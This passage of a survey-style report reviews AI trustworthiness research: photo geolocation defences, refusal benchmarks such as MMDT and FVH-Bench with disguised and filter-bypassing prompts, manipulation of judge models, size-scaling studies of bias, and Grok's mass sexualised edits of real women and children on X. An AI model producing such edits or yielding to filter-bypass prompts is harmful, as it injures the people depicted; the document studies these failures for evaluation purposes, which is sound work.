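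In experiments by Shi and colleagues, erasing visible clues from photographs only lowered GPT-5-mini's share of location guesses within 1 km of the true place from 17.0% to 10.9%, because other clues remained. Their own defence replaces clues instead. A model chooses a distant place with similar terrain and climate, and an image editor changes about three details, such as a sign, to match that place. This lowered the share to 2.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 25.7% to 3.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, at a cost of about 6 cents per photograph.

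Such edits deliberately make a photograph misleading. That may be acceptable for a selfie, but a witness who alters a picture of a crime reduces its value as evidence. The method also can't protect photographs already online in their original form.

### Refusal when open-weight models have the same skill

Refusals protect people less if an attacker can use an open-weight model, whose published weights let anyone run it. The developer can't see what people ask the model, and users can retrain it to remove refusals. Often they don't need to. Qwen3-VL, for example, refused only about 1% of the linking questions that Sun and colleagues asked.

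On Anthropic's photographs, the open-weight Kimi K3 had a median error of 385 km, much larger than Mythos Preview's 37 km. But it located 16.7% of the photographs to within 1 km, compared with 23.7% for Mythos Preview and 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. If every closed model refused to locate photographs, an attacker who switched from Mythos Preview to Kimi K3 would locate only about 30% fewer of them to within 1 km.

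An attacker with several photographs of the same area could reduce even that loss. If each guess succeeded independently, ten photographs would produce at least one guess within 1 km 84% of the time with Kimi K3 and 93% with Mythos Preview. But photographs of one neighbourhood share clues, so the guesses would not be independent, and the attacker would still have to work out which guess was right.

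Refusal by closed models still has some value because it stops people who would not bother to find another model and prevents attackers from using the most accurate systems. A company that runs its own model can also look for patterns, such as one account asking about hundreds of photographs of the same woman, and close the account. Anthropic reports that it has found people using its models for surveillance and has added filters against misuse, though it expects the filters to be imperfect.

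## Benchmarks that score several kinds of trustworthiness

A developer choosing between two models has to weigh several risks at once, but separate studies of bias, privacy and attacks rarely test the same models in the same way. Multi-part benchmarks run many models through the same set of tests and report a score for each kind of trustworthiness, often with an average.

### How such a benchmark is built

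*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced HEIM, an early benchmark of this kind for image generators. The researchers chose 12 aspects to measure, including image quality, originality, bias and toxicity. They then collected 62 scenarios, each a set of prompts for one kind of use, such as logo design, and paired them with metrics. To score bias, for example, they gave a model prompts about occupations and measured the gender skew in its images. People produced some of the ratings and software produced the rest, and the human and automated ratings correlated only weakly.

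None of the 26 models was best on every aspect. DALL·E 2 was best at matching prompts in general, while minDALL-E, a small early generator, was among the best on bias and toxicity.

Two benchmarks can score the same event in opposite ways. One of HEIM's toxicity metrics counts how often Stable Diffusion's filter blacks out an image, because a blackout suggests that the model drew something inappropriate. MMDT counts a blacked-out image as a successful block.

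### Refusals and harmful output in MMDT

MMDT covers safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and robustness to unusual inputs, for both image generators and VLMs. A later benchmark, VMDT, extends the idea to video. MMDT's safety tests for image generators use 1,080 harmful prompts in 36 categories. A third of the prompts are plain requests, a third disguise the request, for instance as fiction, and a third contain text optimised to get past a filter. Xu and colleagues calculated the harmful generation rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the bypass rate, which is the share of prompts that pass the model's safety filter. Both are shares of all the prompts, so the last column below divides the first by the second to give the rate of harmful generation among prompts that passed the filter.

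| Generator | Bypass rate | Harmful generation rate | Harmful share of prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 0.388 | 0.117 | 30% |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.728 | 0.138 | 19% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.997 | 0.206 | 21% |
| Flux | 1.000 | 0.306 | 31% |

Nova Canvas blocked about 367 more prompts than DALL·E 3 but produced only about 23 fewer harmful images, a difference that could be due to chance. With disguised prompts, Nova Canvas still blocked more prompts (32% vs. 5%) but produced more harmful images (15.3% vs. 10.6%), which a benchmark that counted only refusals would not have shown.

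DALL·E 3 may have done better on disguised prompts because OpenAI's software rewrites prompts and could have removed the harmful part. It may also have missed the prompts' implied meaning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model sometimes produces a harmless image only because it did not follow the request, so they report both rates.

Among VLMs, GPT-4V gave harmful answers to 1.4% of the prompts, its successor GPT-4o to 8.9%, and the open model LLaVA to 62.1%. Small differences in these results should be interpreted cautiously because the published table contains an inconsistency. For one type of attack, it lists a harmful rate of 22.1% and a bypass rate of 12.1% for Gemini Pro 1.5, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

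The average also gives every category equal weight because Xu and colleagues wrote ten plain prompts for each, so pictures of flags or alcohol count as much as child sexual abuse material. Two generators with the same harmful generation rate could therefore do very different amounts of damage.

### Why the hallucination scores are so low

A VLM hallucinates when it describes something that is not in the picture, and a generator hallucinates when its picture contradicts the prompt. MMDT tests for this in six scenarios, including distracting symbols, false premises and writing in images. The best generator, Flux, averaged 39.7%, and the best VLM, Amazon's Nova Pro, averaged 46.9%.

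Xu and colleagues ran three other models on a larger pool of items and kept the ones those models did worst on, so these scores do not mean that the models get most ordinary questions wrong. In the scenario with ordinary photographs, the three VLMs used for selection averaged 44% to 51% on the full pool but scored 0% on the items kept. Stable Diffusion 2, one of the generators used for selection, fell from 42.9% to 7.1%.

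Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 40% of the 250 hardest. It would score 40% on a benchmark made up of those 250. Such a benchmark separates strong models well, since they would all score nearly the same on easy questions, but it can't show how often users will encounter a hallucination.

The selection may also penalise models that resemble the ones used to choose the items. LLaVA-Next scored lowest of the ten VLMs on ordinary photographs, and another version of LLaVA was among the models used to select the questions. The three lowest-scoring generators were all versions or derivatives of Stable Diffusion. They may have been weaker, but they could have ranked higher if different models had been used to choose the items.

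### Fairness, privacy and robustness scores

MMDT's group fairness score compares how often each group appears when the prompt doesn't specify one. For gender, it is the gap between the shares of men and women, so a model that draws 75% men scores 0.5 and one that draws equal numbers scores 0. This makes equal shares the standard. The individual fairness score measures whether image quality changes when only the gender, race or age in the prompt changes.

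The group and individual scores did not vary together. Flux had the most skewed group score among the generators, 0.597, and Nova Canvas had one of the least skewed, 0.358, but their individual scores were almost identical at about 2.7. A model can draw mostly women by default and still draw men and women equally well on request. With only eight generators, though, only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

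The individual score is also unstable. Part of it divides one change in quality by another, so it becomes very large when the second change is close to zero. DALL·E 2 averaged 13.7, about five times as much as any other generator, mostly because of a single result of 68.06 for race in prompts about education. Without that result, its average would be 2.8, in line with the rest.

To measure over-correction, Xu and colleagues asked for pictures of 46 historical groups whose members all had the same race or gender. DALL·E 3 got the race or gender wrong in 44.9% of its images and Nova Canvas in 63.6%. Attempts at diversity do not explain all of these errors. SDXL, which has no known tuning for diversity, was wrong in 51.0% of its images, probably because it had not learned who belonged to the groups.

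Refusals distort the fairness results too. Llama 3.2 had the best group score of the VLMs because it declined so many questions. It also had by far the worst over-correction score, 0.995, because refusing to answer a historical question counted as a wrong answer.

The privacy test for generators has a similar weakness. It gives a model the caption of a training image and uses CLIP to measure how closely the output resembles the image. Nova Canvas had the highest similarity, 0.78, and DALL·E 3 the lowest, 0.63. But a generator that follows captions well will produce similar images even if it has memorized nothing, so the score partly measures that skill. Xu and colleagues found no evident pixel-level copying.

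The adversarial robustness test used images altered to fool other models. GPT-4o still answered 90.0% correctly, compared with 85.3% for GPT-4V. This is good evidence that the newer model better resists attacks designed for other models, though we can infer little from it about attacks optimised against GPT-4o itself.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Combining several scores into one requires deciding how much each counts. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on requests whose meaning depends on the picture and the text together. Its safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model handled safely, and its over-rejection score is the share of harmless requests that the model answered normally, so higher is better for both. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results.

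| Model | Safety | Over-rejection | Average, equal weights | Average, safety counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9 | 84.5 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 93.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash beats Qwen3-VL-8B when the two scores count equally, but loses once safety makes up more than about 58% of the total. Developers of a children's app and developers of a tool for crime researchers could reasonably choose different weights and therefore different models. Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Flash on both scores, so it ranks higher whatever the weights.

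Leaving out a test gives it a weight of zero, which can change which model leads. In MMDT's hallucination results, Nova Pro leads GPT-4o by 46.9% to 44.6%. Without the scenario with misleading questions, GPT-4o would lead by 44.9% to 42.1%. In that scenario, software marked an answer as correct if it contained a word such as "no" or "not". This rule matched human judgement on 93 of 100 answers, but it could favour a model that often uses such words.

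### Models too weak to produce the harmful thing

A generator that can't draw legible text can't produce a convincing forged letter. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for current generators, using 669 requests for images that are dangerous because of what they let someone do, such as false records or diagrams of harmful procedures. Three judge models scored each image from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt, how fully it realised the harm and how usable it would be for the harmful purpose.

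| Generator | Refused | Followed the prompt | Realised the harm | Usable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

Of the 11 generators, GPT Image 2 refused most often but had the highest harm score, while Wan 2.7 Image refused least often and had the lowest. Refusals were too rare to offset the difference, since even GPT Image 2 accepted about 95% of the requests. The generators rank almost the same on prompt-following as on harm, with a correlation of 0.96. This is partly by construction, because every prompt asked for something harmful, so following it well usually meant producing the harmful content. Still, without effective refusals, a generator that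 follows prompts better is more dangerous on these requests.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in models that handle both images and text. Its judges gave a refusal 0, a harmless response 1, and a harmful one 2 or 3. When requests came as images, none of the open model Show-o's responses was harmful, compared with 5.5% of GPT-5's. Show-o's average rating was exactly 1.00, so it never refused, since any refusal would have pulled the average below 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.42, so it must have refused most of the time. Show-o probably looked safer on the rate of harmful responses because it was too weak to give a harmful answer, and a better version without more safety training could be much less safe.

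The same caution applies to the ratings for combining several pictures into one. OmniGen2, another open model, produced harmful images for 26.1% of these requests, and GPT-5 did so for 34.8%. GPT-5 still had the lower average rating because it refused more often.

### Judge models and human raters

Judge models make it affordable to score thousands of images, and they agree well with people on ordinary outputs. Zhu and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 between their judges and human raters on 300 images, and UniSAFE's judges reached 0.96. Even judges with high correlations can make errors that matter when harm is rare. If 10% of outputs are harmful, a judge that flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest will produce a measured harm rate of 13.5%. That 3.5-point error is larger than the gap between Nova Canvas and DALL·E 3.

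A judge may also favour models from its own developer. MMDT used GPT-4o to grade answers from GPT-4o. *UniSAFE*, *FVH-Bench* and *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) each average the scores of three judges from different companies, and the last gives this bias as the reason.

People can also manipulate judges' scores deliberately. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that slight changes to an image can raise the quality and safety scores it receives, mainly with judges built on two small open models. This is unlikely to affect a benchmark whose organisers generate the images, but it is a reason not to trust automatic scores for images that competitors submit.

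Human raters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on pairs of answers from language models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month, so a platform that tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 models had become worse. Subtracting the trend measured on other unchanged models reduced the rise to 0.19 points. Raters of images may become stricter in the same way, though the study did not test this.

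### The critique of safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make the broadest criticism in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks. By their count, 81% test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, 79% rely on pass or fail rates, and 89% use a fixed set of test items. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

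Their main objection is that people read refusal rates as if they measured harm in the world. They propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the total and hateful or toxic ones 0.14%. Multiplying these shares by the model's rates of failing to refuse gives about one answered self-harm request per 91,000 requests and one answered hateful or toxic request per 15,000, a sixfold difference. This estimate still leaves out severity and assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts.

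In Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short in 12.5% of the most serious scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate depends on rough assumptions about use, but no benchmark score could have shown the difference.

Liu and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as MMDT often make the danger obvious from either the picture or the text alone, so a model can pass by reacting to one alarming word or object. They rewrote their own picture-and-text requests as text that included what the picture showed. On safety, 12 of the 13 models they compared did worse when they had to combine the picture and the text than when the text alone gave them the same information.

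### The benchmark builders' reply

Benchmark developers can reply that without these benchmarks there would usually be less evidence. Before HEIM, researchers had tested only 11% of the combinations of models and aspects that it covers. Lee and Yasunaga's team released HEIM's generated images and human ratings, so others can check the scores or weight them differently. Multi-part tests have also exposed faults that single scores hide, including the gap between refusals and harm in MMDT.

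Xu and colleagues accept that their results apply to particular versions of models, and that developers could train on the published test items to improve their scores. Their answer is to continually generate new items, using optimisation to find ones that current models fail, and to keep those items private. They have also released the testing software so that others can run it on newer models. These measures address much of the complaint about fixed data, but not the one about known risks, because the software still tests for the kinds of failure its designers chose.

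Adding new items to a benchmark makes it harder to compare a model tested this year with one tested last year, because the tests differ. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to keep changing but also to record the exact versions of the model, prompts and judge. A benchmark can change and still allow comparison between years if its organisers run some unchanged older models on every new edition, which shows how much harder the test has become. This works only while developers keep the older models available.

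## Comparisons of models of different sizes

To study whether a risk grows with capability, researchers test many released models and check whether the results change with the number of parameters. A benchmark score can't show this because it describes only one model. Larger models are usually more accurate, but size is only a rough proxy for capability.

### Why size is hard to isolate

Developers tend to train larger models on more data, and some put more work into their safety training. If the larger models are fairer, the reason could be size, data or safety training. Among the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues attacked with visible alterations, most of the apparent benefit of more data disappeared once they accounted for size. Comparisons by release date are confounded in a similar way. Stereotyping rose and then fell across four versions of Stable Diffusion, but the developers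 had also changed the data and the design.

The crudest method pools all the models and computes a single correlation, so a difference between companies can look like an effect of size. Suppose one company releases only small models with strict safety training, and another releases only large models with none. In the pooled results, harmful output would rise with size even if size made no difference among either company's models.

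Comparing models within a family removes many of the differences other than size that could affect the results. A matched comparison, in which the models also share training data and image resolution, removes more. Even then, the larger model may have trained for longer, or the smaller one may have been distilled from a bigger one.

### Video models in VMDT

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies tests much like MMDT's to video. It covers seven text-to-video models, which generate clips from prompts, and 19 video-to-text models, which answer questions about clips. The paper looks for size trends among the 19, which range from InternVL2.5 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

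The benchmark has three fairness measures. For stereotypes, a video-to-text model watches someone introduce themselves and estimates how likely the person is to have the higher-status of two jobs, such as doctor rather than nurse. The score for gender is

F₁(men) = average estimate for men − average estimate for women

If the model's estimates average 0.62 for men and 0.58 for women, the score is 0.04. Zero means equal treatment, and a negative score means the model favours women. With more than two groups, a group's score is the average of its differences from each of the others. For text-to-video models, the same formula compares how often each group appears in the clips.

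The hiring measure for video-to-text models allows for differences between the candidates themselves. People had already rated how likely each speaker was to get a job interview, so the score compares how far the model departs from those ratings:

F₂(A compared with B) = average of (model − human) for group A − average of (model − human) for group B

The last measure, O, covers over-correction. The model receives two portraits of a historical figure, one accurate and one with the wrong race or gender, and O is the share of cases it gets wrong, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

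Potter and colleagues distinguished the effect of model size from that of model family by fitting a regression with a separate baseline for each family. The table shows the regression's predictions for a model with ten times as many parameters as another in its family.

| Measure | Predicted change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on hallucination tests | +11.1 |
| Favouring men for high-status jobs (F₁) | +3.6 |
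| Favouring older people for high-status jobs (F₁) | +4.8 |
| Favouring Black over White candidates, relative to human ratings (F₂) | +2.5 |
| Over-correction (O) | −9.3 |

Larger models hallucinated less and made fewer historical mistakes, but their stereotype scores rose. The increases were small but not negligible, since gender scores across all 19 models ranged only from −7.5 to 12.2 points. A higher gender score can also be fairer, because a negative score means that a model favours women, as InternVL2.5 did at two of its sizes. A model that went from −7.5 to 4, for example, would treat men and women more equally.

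The hiring result is harder to interpret. All 19 models favoured Black candidates over White and Asian ones, and larger models generally did so more. But the standard for comparison is a set of ratings by online workers. If those workers had rated Black candidates unfairly low, an unbiased model would appear to favour Black candidates.

VMDT tested privacy by having models name the state, city and ZIP code where 200 driving videos were filmed. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.54 with model size. The published significance levels match a sample of all 19 models, including five from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon whose sizes are undisclosed, so the correlation depends partly on estimates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the best at naming locations, which gives their estimated sizes extra influence. In MultiPriv, however, parameter count did not predict how much private information a model revealed.

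Larger models in the same family also lost less accuracy on videos that the researchers had altered to fool three other models. As in MMDT, this shows resistance only to attacks designed for other models. Some kinds of hallucination did not become less common with size. When the researchers drew distracting boxes in clips, the largest version of VideoLLaMA2, with 72 billion parameters, counted correctly 31.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a 7-billion-parameter version. Potter and colleagues suggest that the larger model attended more to the boxes' misleading labels.

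Potter and colleagues found no correlation between model size and the rate of harmful output. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weaker one. The difference between open and closed models was much clearer, as all the open models had higher rates of harmful output. This suggests that safety training is the main influence.

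Closed text-to-video models are not necessarily safer than open ones. Amazon's Nova Reel, a closed model, had the lowest harmful generation rate, 10%, but Pika, also closed, had the highest, 40%. The four open models blocked nothing, and their rates ranged from 24% to 36%. All seven models depicted White people and young people more often than other groups, and five depicted more men than women. For prompts about technology, OpenSora 1.2 generated only young White men.

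### Misleading backgrounds and 194 CLIP-type models

Nineteen models are too few to separate many influences. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Despite the title, these are CLIP-type encoders with no language model attached. They belong to 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets in total.

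The study concerns spurious correlations, in which an irrelevant feature tends to accompany the right answer, as water does in Waterbirds. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading feature is gender, because few of the blond people are men. In UrbanCars, the task is to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as pickups, and there are two misleading features. Each image shows a vehicle pasted onto a city or country background, with an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. In the hardest images, neither the background nor the object matches the vehicle.

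Sarridis and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on both tests and related it to size using Spearman's ρ, which compares rankings instead of raw values. If no two models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by accuracy. Suppose the smallest of four models is the least accurate, the largest is the most accurate, and the middle two are in the wrong order. The values of d are 0, 1, 1 and 0 (ignoring signs), so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

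| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ρ with size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger models are clearly better at ordinary recognition, but size barely predicts how well they handle two misleading features. ImageNet accuracy is not a much better predictor. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

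The last row comes from 11 matched groups, in which the models share a family, a training set, an image resolution and a patch size (the size of the squares into which the encoder cuts a picture). The results vary widely. In 26 comparisons on UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 and the smaller in 13, with one tie. The average fall with size comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2. In all five groups from those families, the second-smallest model did worse than the smallest, by 10 to 48 points. In the 17 comparisons from other families, the larger model did better by an average of about 1.5 points.

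On UrbanCars, the correlation (ρ) between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both agreed with the vehicle, but 0.16 when both were misleading. Larger models were more accurate mainly where the context helped, which suggests that they have learned to use context more than to ignore it. The correlation between training-set size and accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.61 whatever the context.

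The correlation of 0.05 also depends on the wording of the text prompts. It rose to 0.19 when Sarridis and colleagues used 80 standard phrasings instead of their own, but both values are weak. With 194 models, a correlation of 0.19 would normally be statistically significant, though models from the same family are not independent evidence.

Sarridis and colleagues also report that curated data improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. The figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% and models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the gap to curation alone, but DFNDR-2B comes from the developers of the MobileCLIP2 family, so differences in model design and training may explain part of it.

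Other pairs of datasets show no such gain. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, the same as models trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data from the same source. But the models trained on filtered data did much better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%) and ImageNet. Selecting images that closely match their captions may improve recognition without removing the link between vehicles and their surroundings.

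### When prior knowledge overrides the picture

A VLM's knowledge of a picture's subject can also mislead it. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pictures of familiar things, edited so that common knowledge gives the wrong answer. When asked how many legs a five-legged puma has, the models usually answer four. Other pictures show an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, flags with a star missing and chessboards with an extra row.

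Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Across seven kinds of altered or deceptive picture, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer expected from common knowledge, which the paper calls the bias rate. On pictures of animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%, although people counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

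A VLM's encoder often captures the information needed for a correct answer even when the VLM answers incorrectly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder output of LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time. The complete VLM was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered four. The language model had evidently overridden what the encoder detected. *CounterCount* (2026), a later counting benchmark, also traces such errors to priors that VLMs inherit from their language models.

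To study size, Vo and colleagues compared two pairs of open models.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12 billion | 12.15% | 58.96% |
| Pixtral Large | 124 billion | 13.60% | 72.31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 16.62% | 52.56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | 13.87% | 67.94% |

They describe this as a trace of inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse. The bias rate did rise in both pairs, but accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. The kind of mistake changed most. Roughly 30% of the small models' answers were neither correct nor the expected number, compared with roughly 15% of the large models' answers. The larger models mainly made fewer miscellaneous errors and more of the one error that common knowledge predicts.

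In a third pair, by contrast, the larger model was less biased. The Molmo models, which their developers trained specifically to count, had a bias rate of 32.80% with 7 billion parameters and 23.92% with 72 billion. Training on the relevant skill mattered more than size for Moondream, which was also trained to count. It has 2 billion parameters but got 74.36% of the animals right, far more than any of the leading commercial models.

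The newest commercial models in the paper, both from 2025, are Grok 4, which scored 17.71%, and GPT-5, which scored 30.72%. GPT-5's improvement came largely from counting chess pieces, where its accuracy was 84.72%, but its accuracy in counting animals' legs was only 4.76%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores do not describe the leading systems of late 2026.

Training can partly correct this fault. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters initially got none of the altered animals right. Fine-tuning on simple computer-drawn birds and quadrupeds with varying numbers of legs raised their accuracy to 34.6% and 21.8%, respectively. The improvement on logos, flags and other objects was smaller and less consistent, so the models had not learned to check the picture in general.

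### Social stereotypes in REVAL and Melange

Two studies of social bias found more favourable results for large models. *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 VLMs direct questions about people and had them write stories about pictures. It gave each model a bias score from 0 to 100, where higher means less biased. Larger models in a series usually scored better.

| Model series | Smaller version | Larger version |
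|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT | 35.88 | 43.76 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna | 42.93 | 50.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.94 | 66.44 |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | 70.38 | 77.42 |

The gains are similar, between 6.5 and 8 points. InstructBLIP with the Vicuna language model, however, scored lower at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Scores differ more between model series than within them. MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5, an open model, scored 84.41, almost as high as GPT-4o's 85.37.

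Part of the improvement may come from better comprehension, since a model that misreads a picture or a question can give an answer that counts as biased even if no stereotype influenced it. Zhang and colleagues also found that VLMs with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna were generally about 8% better at perception tasks than those with the 7-billion version.

Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested that possibility directly. Their benchmark, from October 2026, turns written scenarios into generated pictures of two people. One scenario concerns a high-school student and an older adult who discuss new technology, and the question is who is out of touch with modern times. Nothing in the picture settles it, so the right answer is always "unknown". The fairness ratio is

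fairness ratio = number of neutral answers ÷ number of all answers

Each of 23 open models answered the questions once from a written description and once from a picture. Every model was less fair with pictures, by 0.291 on average. In a separate check on seven of the models, they were right more than 90% of the time about which person had the relevant trait, so misreading the pictures did not cause the drop in fairness. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 92.6% of the time in that check, but chose the neutral answer to only 8% of the bias questions.

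| Family | Fairness ratio with pictures, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) | 0.129, 0.657, 0.806, 0.852 |
| Qwen3-VL (2, 4, 8 and 32 billion) | 0.034, 0.467, 0.581, 0.795 |
| InternVL3.5 (1, 2, 4, 8, 14 and 38 billion) | 0.262, 0.170, 0.381, 0.568, 0.427, 0.384 |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that how much fairness a model loses between text and pictures depends on its family, not on size alone. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model had the largest loss, 0.525, although it did well with text. But the loss is a poor measure of how fair a model is with pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B lost less, 0.336, mainly because its text score was already low. Size matters more for the fairness ratio itself than their conclusion suggests. Across all 23 models, the rank correlation (ρ) between size and the ratio with pictures is about 0.7, even with InternVL3.5 included.

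The table leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at each step. Rezaei and colleagues compared two models from the Qwen3.6 release and found that the mixture-of-experts version scored 0.542, against 0.800 for the ordinary one. They suggest that the design may limit how well a model connects vision with language. Results from the InternVL3.5 family contradict this, because its mixture-of-experts version scored 0.785, the best in the family by a wide margin.

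The fairness ratio also rewards a model for declining to answer, whatever the reason. Melange contains no questions with a definite answer, so a model that always chose "unknown" would get a perfect score. When models named one of the two people in a picture, they chose the stereotypical one about 73% of the time. A larger model could score better because it has learned when to abstain, even if it keeps the same stereotypical associations.

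### Three meanings of "bias"

The studies that seem to disagree about whether larger models are more biased use "bias" to mean three different things. VMDT, REVAL and Melange measure social stereotypes. Sarridis and colleagues measure reliance on backgrounds and other shortcuts, which involve gender in CelebA but do not involve people in UrbanCars. Vo and colleagues measure reliance on prior knowledge, such as the usual number of legs on a puma.

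The results disagree even for the same two models. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the bias rate on altered pictures rose from 53% to 68%, but the fairness ratio in Melange improved from 0.657 to 0.852. Both results can be true, because knowing a great deal about the world helps a model recognise that a question about two strangers is unanswerable, but also makes it more likely to answer without counting. Results for the SigLIP family are also mixed. Tschannen and colleagues found that its larger models linked fewer random objects with one gender, yet larger versions did worse on UrbanCars.

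Different meanings can't explain all of the disagreement, since VMDT reports that stereotyping increased with model size, while REVAL and Melange mostly found improvement. The form of the question probably matters here. VMDT asks for a number and has no neutral option, so if a model associates men with high-status jobs, its answer will show it. In Melange, the same model can answer "unknown".

The tests also score weak models differently. A model that answered at random would appear perfectly fair in VMDT, because it would give men and women the same average rating, but quite biased in Melange, because it would pick the neutral answer only a third of the time. As models improve from near-random answers, their measured bias can therefore rise in VMDT and fall in Melange.

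Which result matters depends on how someone uses the model. Software that must give every job applicant a score resembles VMDT's test, because the software can't abstain. An assistant that answers questions about photographs is closer to Melange, provided users accept "I can't tell" as an answer. For a factory that wants a VLM to spot a part with one bolt too many, the five-legged puma is the most relevant test, and a larger model with more knowledge of how the part normally looks may be no better at detecting the extra bolt.

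## Records of misuse of deployed image generators

Laboratory tests measure how a model responds to a researcher's prompts, so they can't show how many people will misuse it after release or who the victims will be. The best-documented case of such misuse involves Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In December 2025 and January 2026, Grok produced sexualised edits of real people's photographs on a very large scale. xAI is now part of SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

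### The editing feature and the January restrictions

Users of X can ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. According to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

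Many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, or to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users of X. From 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Grok typically refused to generate nudity but would show people from photographs in revealing clothes, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Many users therefore didn't need to bypass a safeguard to get what they wanted.

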